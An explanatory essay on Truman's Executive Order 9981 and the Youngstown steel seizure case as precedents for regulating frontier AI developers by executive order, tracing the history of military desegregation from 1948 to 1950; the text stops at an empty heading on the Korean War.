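# Truman's Executive Order 9981 as a precedent for binding AI rules made without Congress

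## What gives an executive order legal force

On July 26, 1948, President Harry S. Truman signed Executive Order 9981, which declared a policy of equal treatment and opportunity for everyone in the US armed services, regardless of race, color, religion or national origin. Congress had passed no law requiring it. Could a president also bind the companies that build the most capable AI models by executive order, without a new statute?

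The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia met President Donald Trump at the White House on September 29, 2026, to discuss AI safety, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Some of these private companies hold federal contracts, which gives a president leverage over them as a customer, but their staff do not take orders from the White House as soldiers do.

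An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report (Richards, 2021), explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term or grants a general power to issue such orders. Presidents have issued them since George Washington asked his department heads for an account of their affairs, and nobody now seriously disputes the practice, but lawyers do dispute whether particular orders have the force of law. An order has that force only if the President already holds the power to support it, either from Article II of the Constitution, which sets up the presidency, or from an act of Congress that delegates authority to the President.

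The President writes an executive order in the first person to other officials, as the American Bar Association notes in *What Is an Executive Order*. Those officials must carry out lawful instructions because they work in the branch the President heads. Private citizens and companies are outside that chain of command. Imposing duties on them, with penalties for disobedience, is lawmaking, which the Constitution assigns to Congress. A president can therefore enforce an order against a company only through an official who has power over that company under a statute or a contract.

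On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws. The order did not and could not override those laws, as Bullock (2025) pointed out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, although some headlines suggested that it had. In it, Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and agencies to look for grants they could withhold. Swaner (2025), in *Trump's December 11, 2025 AI Order*, called this a strategy of litigation and leverage, and warned that companies might not rely on the order, since the next president could reverse it.

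A later president can revoke nearly any executive order by issuing another, and Congress can cancel an order that rests on power it delegated. Congress can also validate an order after the fact when the president's authority to issue it was in doubt. President Warren Harding created a petroleum reserve in Alaska by order in 1923, but it was unclear whether he had the authority to include land under water. According to Richards, the Supreme Court held decades later that Congress had cured any defect by acknowledging federal ownership of the reserve in the Alaska Statehood Act.

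### Four ways to influence conduct

The simplest tool a president has is the power to command the government's own personnel, which Truman used in 1948. The president needs nobody's consent to use it, and for the armed forces the Constitution supports it directly by making the president their Commander in Chief. The power does not cover anyone outside the government's workforce.

Contract conditions reach further than commands to agencies, because they apply to companies that sell to the federal government. Presidents usually base them on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act. A company can avoid the conditions by turning down the business, though this may not be much of a choice for a firm that depends on federal sales. A command to agencies can also affect companies. Executive Order 14319, from July 2025, concerns ideological bias in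 the AI systems that federal agencies use, as WashU Law summarizes it. Trump addressed it to the agencies, but it also matters to developers that want to sell to them.

An executive order that uses power Congress has delegated by statute can bind a company whether or not it sells to the government. The Defense Production Act of 1950, for instance, lets the President require firms to put defense orders ahead of other work. But the statute's wording limits the power, and judges interpret that wording.

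Finally, a president can ask companies to act voluntarily, which requires no legal authority. At the September 2026 meeting, the companies signed an accord on internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the accord creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that breaks its word may anger a president who has other ways to hurt it, but the government cannot enforce the accord itself in court.

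### The steel seizure of 1952

Truman's own actions led to the leading case on a president commanding private companies without a statute. In early 1952 the United States was fighting in Korea and controlling wages and prices at home. The steelworkers' contract had expired on December 31, 1951, and their union threatened to strike. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend a settlement but not impose one, and the union kept its members at work in the meantime.

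On March 20 the Board recommended a raise averaging 13¼ cents an hour for 1952, along with other improvements. The union accepted the proposal as a basis for settlement, but the companies wanted permission to raise steel prices by $12 a ton before settling. Truman said in a broadcast to the nation that the industry was already making about $19.50 a ton and that the whole package would cost it $4 or $5 a ton (Truman Library, 1952). He called the companies' demand "about the most outrageous thing I ever heard of." Talks failed, and on April 4 the union gave notice of a nationwide strike to begin just after midnight on April 9.

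Truman went on the air at 10:30 p.m. on April 8, about an hour and a half before the strike deadline. He said the country had no stockpile of the kinds of steel needed for defense, and that a shutdown would stop production of shells and bombs for the troops in Korea. He had signed Executive Order 10340 that day, directing Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the nation's steel mills and keep them running. The union called off the strike. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States, and the order let the firms keep paying dividends and interest.

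Truman cited his authority under the Constitution and laws of the United States, and as President and Commander in Chief. He named no particular statute. He had used almost the same words in the 1948 order.

Truman had statutes he could have used. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 allowed a president to appoint a board of inquiry and then seek a court injunction delaying a strike for 80 days. Truman objected that the board would need a week or two, while the mills stood idle, and that the union had already held off for 99 days. The Defense Production Act contained a procedure for taking property, but the government's lawyers called it "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

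Truman wanted a general power to seize plants in a labor emergency, which Congress had considered in 1947 while writing the Taft-Hartley Act. The House voted more than three to one against an amendment that would have granted it. Congress chose mediation, fact-finding and temporary injunctions instead, and expected a president who needed more power to ask Congress for it.

On April 9, Truman reported the seizure to Congress and acknowledged that lawmakers might prefer some other course, but Congress took no action (Truman Library, 1952). The steel companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer, since the usual way to challenge an order is to sue the official who enforces it. A district judge blocked the seizure on April 30, an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, and the Supreme Court took the case on May 3. On June 2, 1952, the Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet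 & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (Annenberg Classroom).

Truman immediately returned the mills, which the government had held under his order for less than eight weeks, and the strike began the same day. On June 10 he asked a joint session of Congress for a law authorizing seizure. The Senate rejected a proposal similar to his by 47 to 32, then voted 49 to 30 to request that he use the Taft-Hartley Act, according to a note to the Truman Library (1952) text of the speech. The strike lasted 53 days.

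### How the justices reasoned

In the Court's opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), Justice Hugo Black began from the rule that a president's power to issue an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." He found no statute that authorized the seizure, expressly or by implication. Two statutes let the President take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met those conditions. In 1947, Congress had refused to adopt seizure as a way to settle labor disputes.

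That left the Constitution as the only possible source of authority for the seizure. Black accepted that military commanders have broad powers in a theater of war, but he did not think those powers extended to taking private property at home to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. He also found no authority in the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, reasoning that this duty does not include making laws. The President's part in lawmaking is to recommend bills and to veto them. Even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without congressional permission, Black concluded, Congress had not lost its authority as a result.

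Black also observed that Truman had drafted the order the way Congress writes a statute. It gave reasons for a policy, proclaimed the policy as a rule of conduct, and authorized an official to issue further regulations. The obvious draft of a presidential AI rule would have much the same structure, with a preamble on the dangers, a set of duties for developers, and an instruction to an agency to fill in the details. Without a statute behind it, such a draft would conflict with Black's opinion.

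According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, only Black and Justice William O. Douglas in the majority insisted on specific constitutional or statutory authority for a seizure. Douglas separately reasoned that the government must compensate the owners of a plant it takes over, and that since only Congress can raise the money, only Congress can authorize the taking. Chief Justice Fred Vinson and two other justices dissented, believing that the military and economic emergency justified what Truman did.

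Justice Felix Frankfurter concentrated on the history, counting at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had provided for seizures, each time with limits and safeguards. He treated the 1947 decision as if Congress had expressly told the President not to seize. He did not decide what a president might do if Congress had never legislated on the subject, or whether a short seizure might stand if it expired automatically unless Congress approved it. A lawyer defending an emergency AI order would probably start with these open questions, although Frankfurter did not indicate how he would have answered them.

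Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence has had more influence than Black's opinion, and courts still use it when they review presidential action. Jackson, who had advised Franklin Roosevelt as his Attorney General, thought presidential power was less fixed than Black implied. He argued that its extent depends on what Congress has done, and he sorted the possibilities into three categories.

1. The President acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. Power is then at its maximum, because it combines the President's own authority with everything Congress can delegate, and a challenger carries a heavy burden. Trump's order of April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants operating during the COVID-19 pandemic is an example of an order that claimed this footing, since it invoked the Defense Production Act.

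2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," where the President has only independent powers to rely on and the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. Presidents once set aside public land for special uses without any specific statute. They had issued at least 252 such orders by 1910, Congress had let them stand, and in *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915) the Supreme Court upheld the practice. Congress later replaced this implied power with an express and limited one.

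3. The President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Power is then at its "lowest ebb," and the action survives only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Jackson placed the steel seizure here, because Congress had already laid down other procedures and Truman had followed none of them.

The Court conceded in 1981 that real cases fall along a spectrum rather than into three distinct categories, as Richards notes. The hard cases for AI are likely to fall between congressional silence and refusal. The steel opinions do not settle whether Congress has refused a power or merely failed to decide when a bill to regulate developers dies. The refusal they relied on was unusually clear, because Congress had debated seizure, voted it down and enacted a different scheme. A bill that never reaches a vote is much weaker evidence of what Congress wants. That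 would help a president argue that an AI order falls in the twilight zone, but the order would still need some independent presidential power to support it, and it is not obvious what power over a private software company that would be.

Jackson did not accept an emergency as a substitute for authorization by Congress. He noted that Congress could grant emergency powers quickly and often had. In 1939 the Attorney General had listed 99 emergency statutes that a president could invoke when needed. Jackson also warned legislators that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers," because no court could keep power in their hands if they failed to use it.

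Truman invoked his title as Commander in Chief in both 1948 and 1952. Jackson was willing to read the President's command over the armed forces generously, at least when they face the outside world, though he noted that Congress may also make rules for them. But he wrote that the title did not make the President "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants." Truman commanded the forces he instructed in 1948, but he had no such command over the steel companies he tried to run in 1952. Frontier AI developers are in the same position as those companies, except where a statute or a contract gives the President some power over them.

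## Why Truman acted by order in 1948, and on what authority

At the end of World War II the US Army kept its Black soldiers in separate units, as it had since the Civil War. Early in 1945 commanders in Europe made an exception and added Black platoons to white infantry companies. In a survey of about 250 white officers and sergeants from those companies, 77 percent said their opinion of Black soldiers had improved, and none said it had worsened. The Army still planned to keep segregated units in peacetime, with a quota on Black soldiers. The Navy had officially opened its general service to Black sailors, but few served in it.

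Black veterans came home to a wave of violence in 1946. On February 12, police in South Carolina attacked Isaac Woodard, who was riding a bus home in his Army uniform hours after his honorable discharge, and left him permanently blind. A classroom edition of *Executive Order 9981, On the Desegregation of the Military* (1948) mentions a note Truman sent to Attorney General Tom Clark about the case, asking for action.

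That September Walter White, head of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), took a delegation to the White House and described the year's lynchings. In *The President Intervenes*, a chapter of the Army's official history of integration, Morris MacGregor quotes White's account of Truman's reply: "My God! I had no idea it was as terrible as that!" In December Truman set up the President's Committee on Civil Rights by executive order, because a hostile Congress might have shelved the idea.

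Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric, chaired the fifteen-member committee. Its report, *To Secure These Rights*, published on October 29, 1947, called for a federal law against lynching, a permanent commission on fair employment and an end to discrimination in voting. The committee also wanted Congress to pass legislation, and the armed services then to issue regulations, to end military segregation in everything from recruitment to mess halls.

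Truman sent Congress a civil rights message on February 2, 1948, and Southern senators immediately threatened a filibuster to prevent a vote. He did not ask Congress to enact his civil rights committee's recommendations on the armed forces, although the National Archives Foundation's *Executive Order 9981* says he asked for all of the committee's recommendations to be enacted. He told Congress that the services' racial practices were a matter for the executive, and that he had already instructed the Secretary of Defense to eliminate the remaining discrimination as rapidly as possible.

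Truman never asked Congress for a law desegregating the forces. MacGregor explains that he wanted a new draft law and a program of universal military training, and did not want to lose either in a fight over race. The filibuster threat therefore accounts for the failure of his wider civil rights program better than for the 1948 order.

### Randolph's campaign against a segregated draft

The draft bill gave A. Philip Randolph leverage. Randolph was president of the Brotherhood of Sleeping Car Porters, a Black railroad union, and had threatened Franklin Roosevelt with a march on Washington in 1941. In 1947 he and Grant Reynolds, a clergyman and New York politician, formed the Committee Against Jim Crow in Military Service and Training. They wanted any new draft or training law to prohibit segregation.

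In the spring of 1948 A. Philip Randolph told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he would "openly counsel, aid, and abet" young men of both races in refusing a segregated draft. He said he would ask Black veterans to recruit their younger brothers to the resistance, and parents to support sons who went to prison. Senator Wayne Morse of Oregon warned him that such statements could lead to a charge of treason in a national emergency. Randolph answered that Black Americans who fought for their rights were serving democracy.

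Most civil rights organizations condemned segregation but would not endorse breaking the law. Students were more willing. In an NAACP poll of about 2,200 Black college students, roughly three-quarters of them veterans, 71 percent favored Randolph's proposal, though not all of them were ready to go to jail for it. Asked what they would do if called to register that day, 14 percent said they would refuse, 23 percent would register but not serve, 24 percent would serve, and 39 percent were unsure. In a real war emergency, 51 percent would serve only if the government abolished segregation. *Newsweek*, whose figures Senator Richard Russell of Georgia put into the Congressional Record (1948), cautioned that the sample was not scientific.

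Secretary of Defense James Forrestal hoped to calm matters by persuasion. He favored integration but doubted he had the authority to impose it, since the National Security Act of 1947 gave him only "general" authority over services that still ran their own affairs. He also thought orders were a poor way to change attitudes. On April 26 he brought fifteen Black leaders or their representatives to the Pentagon, expecting them to be more moderate than Randolph's group. They declined to act as advisers while the services practiced segregation, and Forrestal had to announce their refusal himself.

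Randolph's pledge may have had more effect than MacGregor suggests. MacGregor finds no visible effect on the President or Congress that spring, but Russell told the Senate that any administration would be tempted to give way if it faced prosecuting several hundred thousand men just before an election, and White House staff showed Randolph the order before Truman issued it. Randolph and Reynolds called off the campaign in August.

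### What Congress did in the 1948 draft law

The military draft bill reached the Senate floor in June, and senators from opposite sides tried to write a racial policy into it. Senator William Langer, a North Dakota Republican who opposed the draft altogether, offered civil rights amendments that would have, among other things, banned segregation in the armed forces, punished the lynching of servicemen, and denied military contracts to employers who discriminated.

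The Senate tabled or defeated all but one of Langer's amendments. Parker (1948), in *Both Parties Uphold Army Jim Crow*, an article for the Trotskyist newspaper *The Militant*, gave the vote on segregation as 67 to 7. The one amendment that passed, by 37 to 35, barred states from making draftees pay a poll tax to vote. Most of the non-Southern senators who voted against Langer said they did not oppose the measures themselves but wanted to consider them separately from the draft. Parker called this an alibi, since Republicans had dropped the objection when the poll tax amendment came up. Even so, a vote to keep a subject out of a bill is weaker evidence of what Congress wanted than a vote to require segregation would have been.

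On June 8, Russell proposed an amendment to protect segregation in the armed services. Anyone who registered for the draft or enlisted could state in writing that he wanted to serve only with men of his own race, and the services would have to honor his choice. Russell defined a "unit" as any group that shared housing, meals, sanitary facilities or recreation. An officer who knowingly assigned a man against his stated preference could be tried for conduct unbecoming an officer and a gentleman.

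Most of Russell's speech was an attack on integration. He used Army and public health figures on venereal disease and crime to argue that mixed units would endanger white soldiers. He also cited General Dwight Eisenhower, who had told the Armed Services Committee that he favored separate Black platoons inside larger mixed units. But Russell also discussed the President's powers, to answer colleagues who thought the amendment unnecessary.

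Russell reminded senators that Truman had announced more than once that he meant to end discrimination in the armed forces, and Truman's own civil rights committee treated segregation as a form of discrimination. If Congress passed no law, Russell said, "there can be no question as to the constitutional power of the President" to carry out that decision. He told senators they would have only themselves to blame for the result.

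Forrestal opposed the Russell amendment, and Senator Robert Taft of Ohio warned him that both the amendment and Langer's proposed ban on segregation could block the bill. Congress rejected both. The Senate first passed the bill 78 to 10, according to a 1948 article in the Marxists Internet Archive. It approved the final version after a filibuster in which Senator Glen Taylor of Idaho spoke for a total of 11 hours and Langer filled in while he slept, according to the Gisborne Herald's *U.S. Senate Passes Conscription Bill* (1948). The House vote on June 19 was 259 to 136, according to Voteview's *80th Congress > House > Vote 158*. The act neither required nor prohibited segregated units.

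### The convention and Truman's motives

With the draft law secure, Truman no longer had to fear that Southern senators would block it if he acted against segregation. He also faced an election in November. His adviser Clark Clifford had urged him in November 1947 to concentrate on minority voters, and had discounted the danger of a Southern revolt. Henry Wallace, running for president to Truman's left, was telling Black audiences that a president who meant to end Army segregation could simply force out the Secretary of the Army. The Republican platform opposed segregation in the armed forces.

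At the Democratic convention in July, party managers proposed a mild civil rights plank to keep the South from leaving. Hubert Humphrey, the mayor of Minneapolis, led a floor fight for a stronger one and won. The new plank called on Congress to guarantee rights including equal treatment in the service and defense of the nation. Delegates from Alabama and Mississippi walked out. Truman told Forrestal that he had not wanted to go as far as the platform did, but he was determined to run on it.

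The plank called on Congress to act, but the President already controlled the government's workforce. His aides had been studying what he could do without Congress, and one of them, Oscar Ewing, later recalled that they had settled on an executive order as early as October 1947. If so, the idea came before the message to Congress, Randolph's testimony and the convention, and Truman waited nine months to act on it. He signed the order twelve days after the convention closed.

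Historians weigh his motives differently. MacGregor treats the order as a practical response to several pressures, with politics shaping its content and timing. Black Americans made up about a tenth of the country's manpower, the Soviet Union was blockading Berlin, and the United States was competing for the sympathy of colonized peoples who could see how it treated its own soldiers. Farrell Evans, writing for History, gives more weight to the aides who convinced Truman that he needed Black voters after the Southern defections. Geoffrey Jensen combines political, personal and Cold War reasons, and stresses that Truman had to abandon the social norms he grew up with. Patrick Charles, in *The Long Fight to Achieving Military Integration*, an article for the Air Force's historical agency, focuses less on the President than on years of lobbying by Black organizations.

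Truman's personal convictions only partly explain the order. He came from a family that had sided with the Confederacy, and in 1940 he assured a Black audience that he was not calling for social equality. As late as 1961 he called the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on interstate buses, "meddlesome intruders." But he appointed the civil rights committee in 1946, well before the campaign, and he kept to its program after it had begun to split his party. Conviction probably explains why he wanted to act, but the election and the draft explain much better why he acted in July 1948 and why he began with the armed forces, the one large institution he could command.

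### The text of the order

Clifford, Ewing and Philleo Nash, a White House specialist on minority affairs, drafted the order. Nash argued against condemning segregation outright. He wanted Truman to require, in the platform's words, equal treatment and opportunity, and to appoint a committee that would lead the services to see for themselves how inefficient segregation was. The drafters assumed the services would soon find equal treatment impossible in a segregated system.

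*Executive Order 9981* (Truman, 1948) opens by stating that the armed services must maintain "the highest standards of democracy." Truman cites as his authority the Constitution, "the statutes of the United States," and his position as Commander in Chief, but he names no particular statute. The Attorney General approved the order's form and legality.

Truman's order made "equality of treatment and opportunity" in the services "the policy of the President." Forrestal's aide Marx Leva had suggested that the policy come from the government or the executive branch as a whole, but Truman rejected this. The order covers race, color, religion and national origin, but not sex.

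The order does not contain the words "segregation" or "integration." Leaving them out made it less offensive to voters who supported segregation, but it also let the services claim to comply without integrating. Under the "separate but equal" doctrine, which the Supreme Court had not yet abandoned, an Army lawyer could argue that Black soldiers in separate units already had equal treatment if their quarters, pay and rations matched. Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army and a defender of segregated units, read the draft twice and said that he wholeheartedly approved. Truman partly clarified the order three days after signing it, when he told a press conference that he expected it to end segregation in the forces.

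The order required the services to put the policy into effect "as rapidly as possible," with due regard for the time they needed to make changes "without impairing efficiency or morale." Forrestal had asked Truman not to set deadlines, and Truman agreed. He again declined to set a date at the press conference. The Army could therefore delay while claiming to comply, and could justify the delay by citing efficiency and morale, its usual arguments for segregation.

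The rest of the order sets up a seven-member advisory committee, later known as the Fahy Committee after its chairman. The committee may examine the services' rules and practices and recommend changes to the President and the service secretaries, but it cannot order a service to do anything. Every federal department must cooperate with it, and military and civilian personnel must testify and produce documents when it asks. It lasts until the President ends it by another executive order.

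Executive Order 9981 included no penalties. Truman did not need them, because he could discipline, transfer or dismiss the subordinates it bound, and it imposed no duty on anyone outside the government. A company with an Army contract could keep segregating its own workers without violating the order.

On the same day, Truman signed Executive Order 9980, which required federal departments to employ civilians without discrimination. It made each department's head responsible for the result and created a Fair Employment Board in the Civil Service Commission to review complaints on appeal. Like Executive Order 9981, it covered the government's own employees. The permanent commission Truman wanted for private employment still needed an act of Congress, and the bill was stalled there.

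### The order in Jackson's categories

In 1948, Russell reasoned about presidential power in much the same way as Justice Jackson later did when he set out his three categories in the 1952 steel seizure case. Russell reminded the Senate that Article II makes the President Commander in Chief, while Article I gives Congress the power "to make rules for the government and regulation of the land and naval forces." He thought the President had almost autocratic power over the services until Congress passed a law, which the President then had to obey.

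A critic could try to place the order in Jackson's lowest category, acts against the will of Congress, because the Senate had voted overwhelmingly against a ban on segregation seven weeks before Truman signed it. In the steel case, justices gave weight to a similar fact, the House's 1947 vote against plant seizures.

The comparison is weak, however, because Congress followed the 1947 vote with its own strike procedure but enacted no rule in 1948 on the racial makeup of units. It also refused to protect segregation, after Russell had told senators what the President would do if they did not. Langer's amendment would have taken the decision away from the President by requiring integration, so its defeat left him with whatever discretion he already had.

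Older law gives little reason to doubt Truman's authority to integrate the forces. Russell mentioned an 1866 act that had created Black regiments, but he used it to argue that separate units were traditional and workable. He did not claim that it barred the President from integrating the forces, though he had good reason to say so if he believed it.

The order also doesn't fit comfortably in the highest category, because Truman referred only generally to "the statutes" and did not identify a law that gave him power to end segregation. It fits better in the middle category, the "zone of twilight," where Truman needed an independent power. He had a strong one, since deciding which soldiers serve together is close to the core of military command.

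The order's legal strength still depended on Congress not having passed a conflicting law. If Russell's amendment had passed, Truman would have had to argue that Congress could not regulate the makeup of military units, even though the Constitution gives it power to make rules for the armed forces. He could still have integrated men who expressed no preference, but an officer who followed a presidential order to integrate men who had expressed one would have risked a trial under the statute.

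Russell tried again in 1950 by getting a provision for voluntary segregation into that year's military draft bill. Majority Leader Scott Lucas moved to delete it, and the Senate agreed by 42 to 29, according to Fascinating Politics' *Civil Rights in 1950* (2024). By then senators knew that Truman had acted on segregation in the military without legislation from Congress, and a majority chose not to overrule him.

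## How the armed forces were integrated, 1948 to 1954

For more than a year, Executive Order 9981 changed little in the Army. The week Truman signed it, General Omar Bradley, the Army's chief of staff, told instructors at Fort Knox, Kentucky, that the Army would have to keep segregation as long as it was the national pattern. He did not know about the order or that reporters were present, and he later apologized to Truman. But he had described Army policy accurately. In March 1949 the Army told its commanders that the existing rules, which kept Black soldiers in separate units, would stay in effect until further notice.

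Opponents in Congress did not attack the order. In *Service Interests Versus Presidential Intent*, a chapter of his official history, MacGregor points out that Congress had already passed that year's draft and defense spending acts, the easiest places to attach an amendment. Many people also expected Truman to lose the November election. He won, so the services could no longer hope that a new president would drop the policy. The Fahy Committee held its first meeting on January 12, 1949.

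### The Fahy Committee

Charles Fahy, a former U.S. Solicitor General, chaired the committee. Two of its seven members were Black: Lester Granger, who headed the National Urban League, a civil rights organization, and John Sengstacke, publisher of the *Chicago Defender*. William Stevenson was president of Oberlin College, and Dwight Palmer was president of the General Cable Corporation. The other two members, Alphonsus Donahue and Charles Luckman, were businessmen. Donahue died in July 1949 and Luckman took no active part, so five members signed the final report.

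The group, formally the President's Committee on Equality of Treatment and Opportunity in the Armed Services, described its work in *Freedom to Serve* (1950). It heard 67 witnesses, whose testimony filled 1,025 pages, and held more than 40 meetings. Its investigators visited ten Army posts, seven Air Force bases, and eight Navy ships and stations. The services' personnel offices opened their records, and their specialists conferred with the committee's staff from day to day.

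Some committee members wanted Fahy to "lay down the law to the services." He disagreed, as MacGregor recounts in *The Fahy Committee Versus the Department of Defense*. The armed forces had just won a world war, and Fahy expected the public to side with the generals in an open fight. He also thought that if the committee issued recommendations and disbanded, the services could ignore them. He preferred to negotiate until each service had a program under way. When he warned Truman that this would be slow, Truman told him to take all the time he needed.

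### The Navy, the Air Force and the Marine Corps

The Navy had opened every type of assignment to Black sailors in February 1946, more than two years before the order. It had changed its policy during the war, when the draft brought in more Black sailors than the Navy could employ on shore and in harbor craft. In August 1944 it placed Black sailors in the white crews of 25 auxiliary ships, at no more than 10 percent of each crew, and found that this caused no trouble.

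In December 1948, though, 62 percent of Black sailors still worked in the separate Steward's Branch, and the whole Navy had four Black officers. The committee asked for more active recruiting and for chief stewards to hold the grade of chief petty officer. The Navy agreed in June 1949, but recruiting had disappointing results. After Navy representatives visited Southern cities that fall to promote college scholarships for future officers, 2,700 Black students applied to take the preliminary exam, but only 250 took it and two passed.

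Air Force officers had begun studying their use of Black airmen before Truman signed the order, and concluded that segregation wasted manpower. Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, supported them. He had integrated a St. Louis electrical manufacturer during the war. Symington asked Truman whether he was serious about the order, and Truman said he was. Symington's assistant secretary, Eugene Zuckert, recalled that Symington gave him about eight reasons for integrating, the last being "because I said do it."

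The Air Force planned to break up its all-Black fighter wing in Ohio and assign qualified Black airmen to any unit. The plan's first version capped Black airmen at 10 percent of a unit and let commanders decide who was better suited to a Black unit. The committee objected to both provisions, and the Air Force had removed them by the time it announced the policy in May 1949. The committee credited the order with spurring the plan, while MacGregor stresses that much of the staff study preceded the order. The order probably mattered most in helping Symington overcome opposition among his own senior officers.

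By January 31, 1950, eight months into the program, the Air Force had cut its Black units from 106 to 59, and the committee counted about 74 percent of its 25,702 Black personnel as integrated. That count included 7,318 people in training or on their way to new assignments. Without them, the share was about 63 percent. Personnel experts who screened Black airmen at eight bases found that 12 to 37 percent qualified for further technical schooling. Commanders told the committee's staff that racial incidents had become less frequent.

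The Marine Corps moved toward integration mainly to save money. It was getting fewer than twenty Black recruits a month, and they had to wait until there were enough of them to fill a separate training platoon. General Clifton Cates, the commandant, approved integrated recruit training in September 1949. But he opposed integrating the rest of the corps, and his planners kept finding separate work for Black marines, such as guarding inactive naval facilities.

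### The Army's case for segregation

The Army had more Black personnel than the other services and was more determined to keep them segregated. In November 1948 Black soldiers made up 9.8 percent of the Army, against 6 percent of the Air Force and 4.3 percent of the Navy. The Army also accepted men whose test scores were too low for the other two services, including many Black recruits who had little schooling.

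In December 1948 Royall, the Secretary of the Army, proposed an experiment with integrated units, but only if the other services joined in. He thought they would probably refuse, which would give the Army an excuse to drop the idea. Symington called the experiment artificial and unfair to Black servicemen, and a Navy captain warned that integrating officers' quarters could cause a mutiny. Royall left office in 1949. According to the National Guard, he was forced to retire.

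Army leaders told the committee that integration would damage morale, because many white soldiers would refuse to serve with Black soldiers or obey Black superiors. They did not deny the force of the moral case against segregation, but argued that fighting strength had to come first. Edwin Kenworthy, the committee's executive secretary, suggested that the committee argue from fighting strength too, by asking whether the Army used its Black soldiers efficiently.

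Roy Davenport, a Black civilian who worked in the Army's personnel management office, supplied the evidence. In April 1949 Kenworthy invited him to an informal gathering at his own home to meet Fahy. Fahy was inclined to approve an Army statement on equal opportunity until Davenport told him that it "isn't worth the paper it's written on." Davenport explained that its wording was vague enough for training centers to keep excluding qualified Black soldiers without violating it. Fahy reread the statement in a corner of the room, and witnesses remembered his face flushing with anger.

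Davenport and Major James Fowler, a Black West Point graduate, then took the committee through the Army's personnel records. The Army sorted its jobs into 490 specialties, and 198 of them had no positions for Black soldiers. The Army was short of men in many of these 198 specialties; it needed 143 more transmitter attendants, for example. Of the 106 school courses available after basic training, only 21 were open to Black soldiers. The Army reasoned that it would be wasteful to train a Black soldier for a job that did not exist in any Black unit.

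The committee accepted that Black soldiers scored lower on average on the Army's classification test. In March 1949, 38 percent of them scored 90 or above, compared with 67 percent of white soldiers. But the Army was using this group difference to exclude individuals who qualified. It was also concentrating its lowest-scoring soldiers in the same units. In World War II it found that a white unit became dangerously ineffective if more than 5 to 10 percent of its men were in the lowest of the five test grades, yet it sent Black units into battle with 49 percent in that grade.

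The Army also had a quota that limited Black soldiers to 10 percent of its strength. From April to November 1949 the quota was full, so the Army accepted no new Black recruits, however well qualified. But it still let Black soldiers reenlist, and 41 percent of those who reenlisted between March and June scored below 80, the lowest standard it set for new recruits in that period.

### The 1950 settlement

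In May 1949 the committee asked the Army to open every job and school to qualified soldiers regardless of race, to assign soldiers to any unit according to ability, and to abolish the quota. It did not ask the Army to dissolve all its Black units at once. Davenport had warned that this would cause administrative confusion, and the members feared an outcry in Congress. They expected segregated units to disappear gradually once trained Black soldiers could fill vacancies anywhere.

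Gordon Gray, who replaced Royall, at first defended the existing policy. He argued that separate units let Black soldiers develop as leaders without "overshadowing competition" from better-educated white soldiers. Louis Johnson, who had succeeded Forrestal as Secretary of Defense, rejected two Army replies to his directive on equal opportunity. But he wanted the controversy to end, and on September 30, 1949, he approved a third reply without consulting the committee.

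The new plan opened all jobs and schools to Black soldiers but kept the quota. It also didn't provide for sending trained Black specialists to white units, so a Black soldier could learn to repair radios and then find that no unit open to him needed a radio repairman. Fahy rejected the plan, and Truman supported him by telling reporters that it was only a progress report and that he wanted the Army integrated.

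Some commanders took the plan as permission to put Black specialists in white units. On October 27 Army staff officers sent a second message forbidding this. Kenworthy deliberately left his Pentagon desk unlocked because he suspected that Black employees in the message centers would alert him to anything improper. A few days later he found a copy of the message in a drawer and took it to an editor at the *Washington Post*. Gray was furious when he learned of the message from the press, and had it withdrawn.

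The committee could not overrule the Army, but it could embarrass the President by making the dispute public. White House staff told the Army to submit its revised policy to them before publishing it, and said Truman's approval would depend on Fahy's opinion. On December 9 Kenworthy telephoned Philleo Nash, one of the aides who had drafted the 1948 order, and read him a press statement Fahy had prepared. Nash asked the committee to write down what the order required, and told Kenworthy he thought the White House would make the Army comply.

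On December 27 Fahy met Gray and General J. Lawton Collins, who had replaced Bradley as chief of staff. MacGregor thinks White House pressure played a major part in what followed, but also credits Fahy with convincing both men that the committee was right about assignments. Collins had seen Black platoons fight well alongside white ones in Europe in 1945, and cared more about how well the Army worked than about defending its traditions.

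On January 16, 1950, the Army issued a regulation requiring commanders to assign Black soldiers with certain scarce skills to any unit that needed them, and it published a first list of 40 such specialties. For other skilled vacancies, commanders could choose whether to assign Black soldiers to white units. Soldiers in mixed units would share barracks and meals. On March 27, the Army announced that it would drop its racial quota on enlistment in April.

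The committee submitted its report on May 22 and told Truman that all its recommendations were "now in effect." Truman disbanded it on July 6, less than two weeks after North Korea invaded South Korea. But Gray and Collins had done little to carry out the Army's new policy, and most Black specialists still went to Black units. A board of senior officers had advised Gray in February to keep both segregation and the quota, though he and Collins did not adopt that advice. By May 1951 Kenworthy had concluded that the Army had not done what it agreed to do.

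### What the Korean War changed

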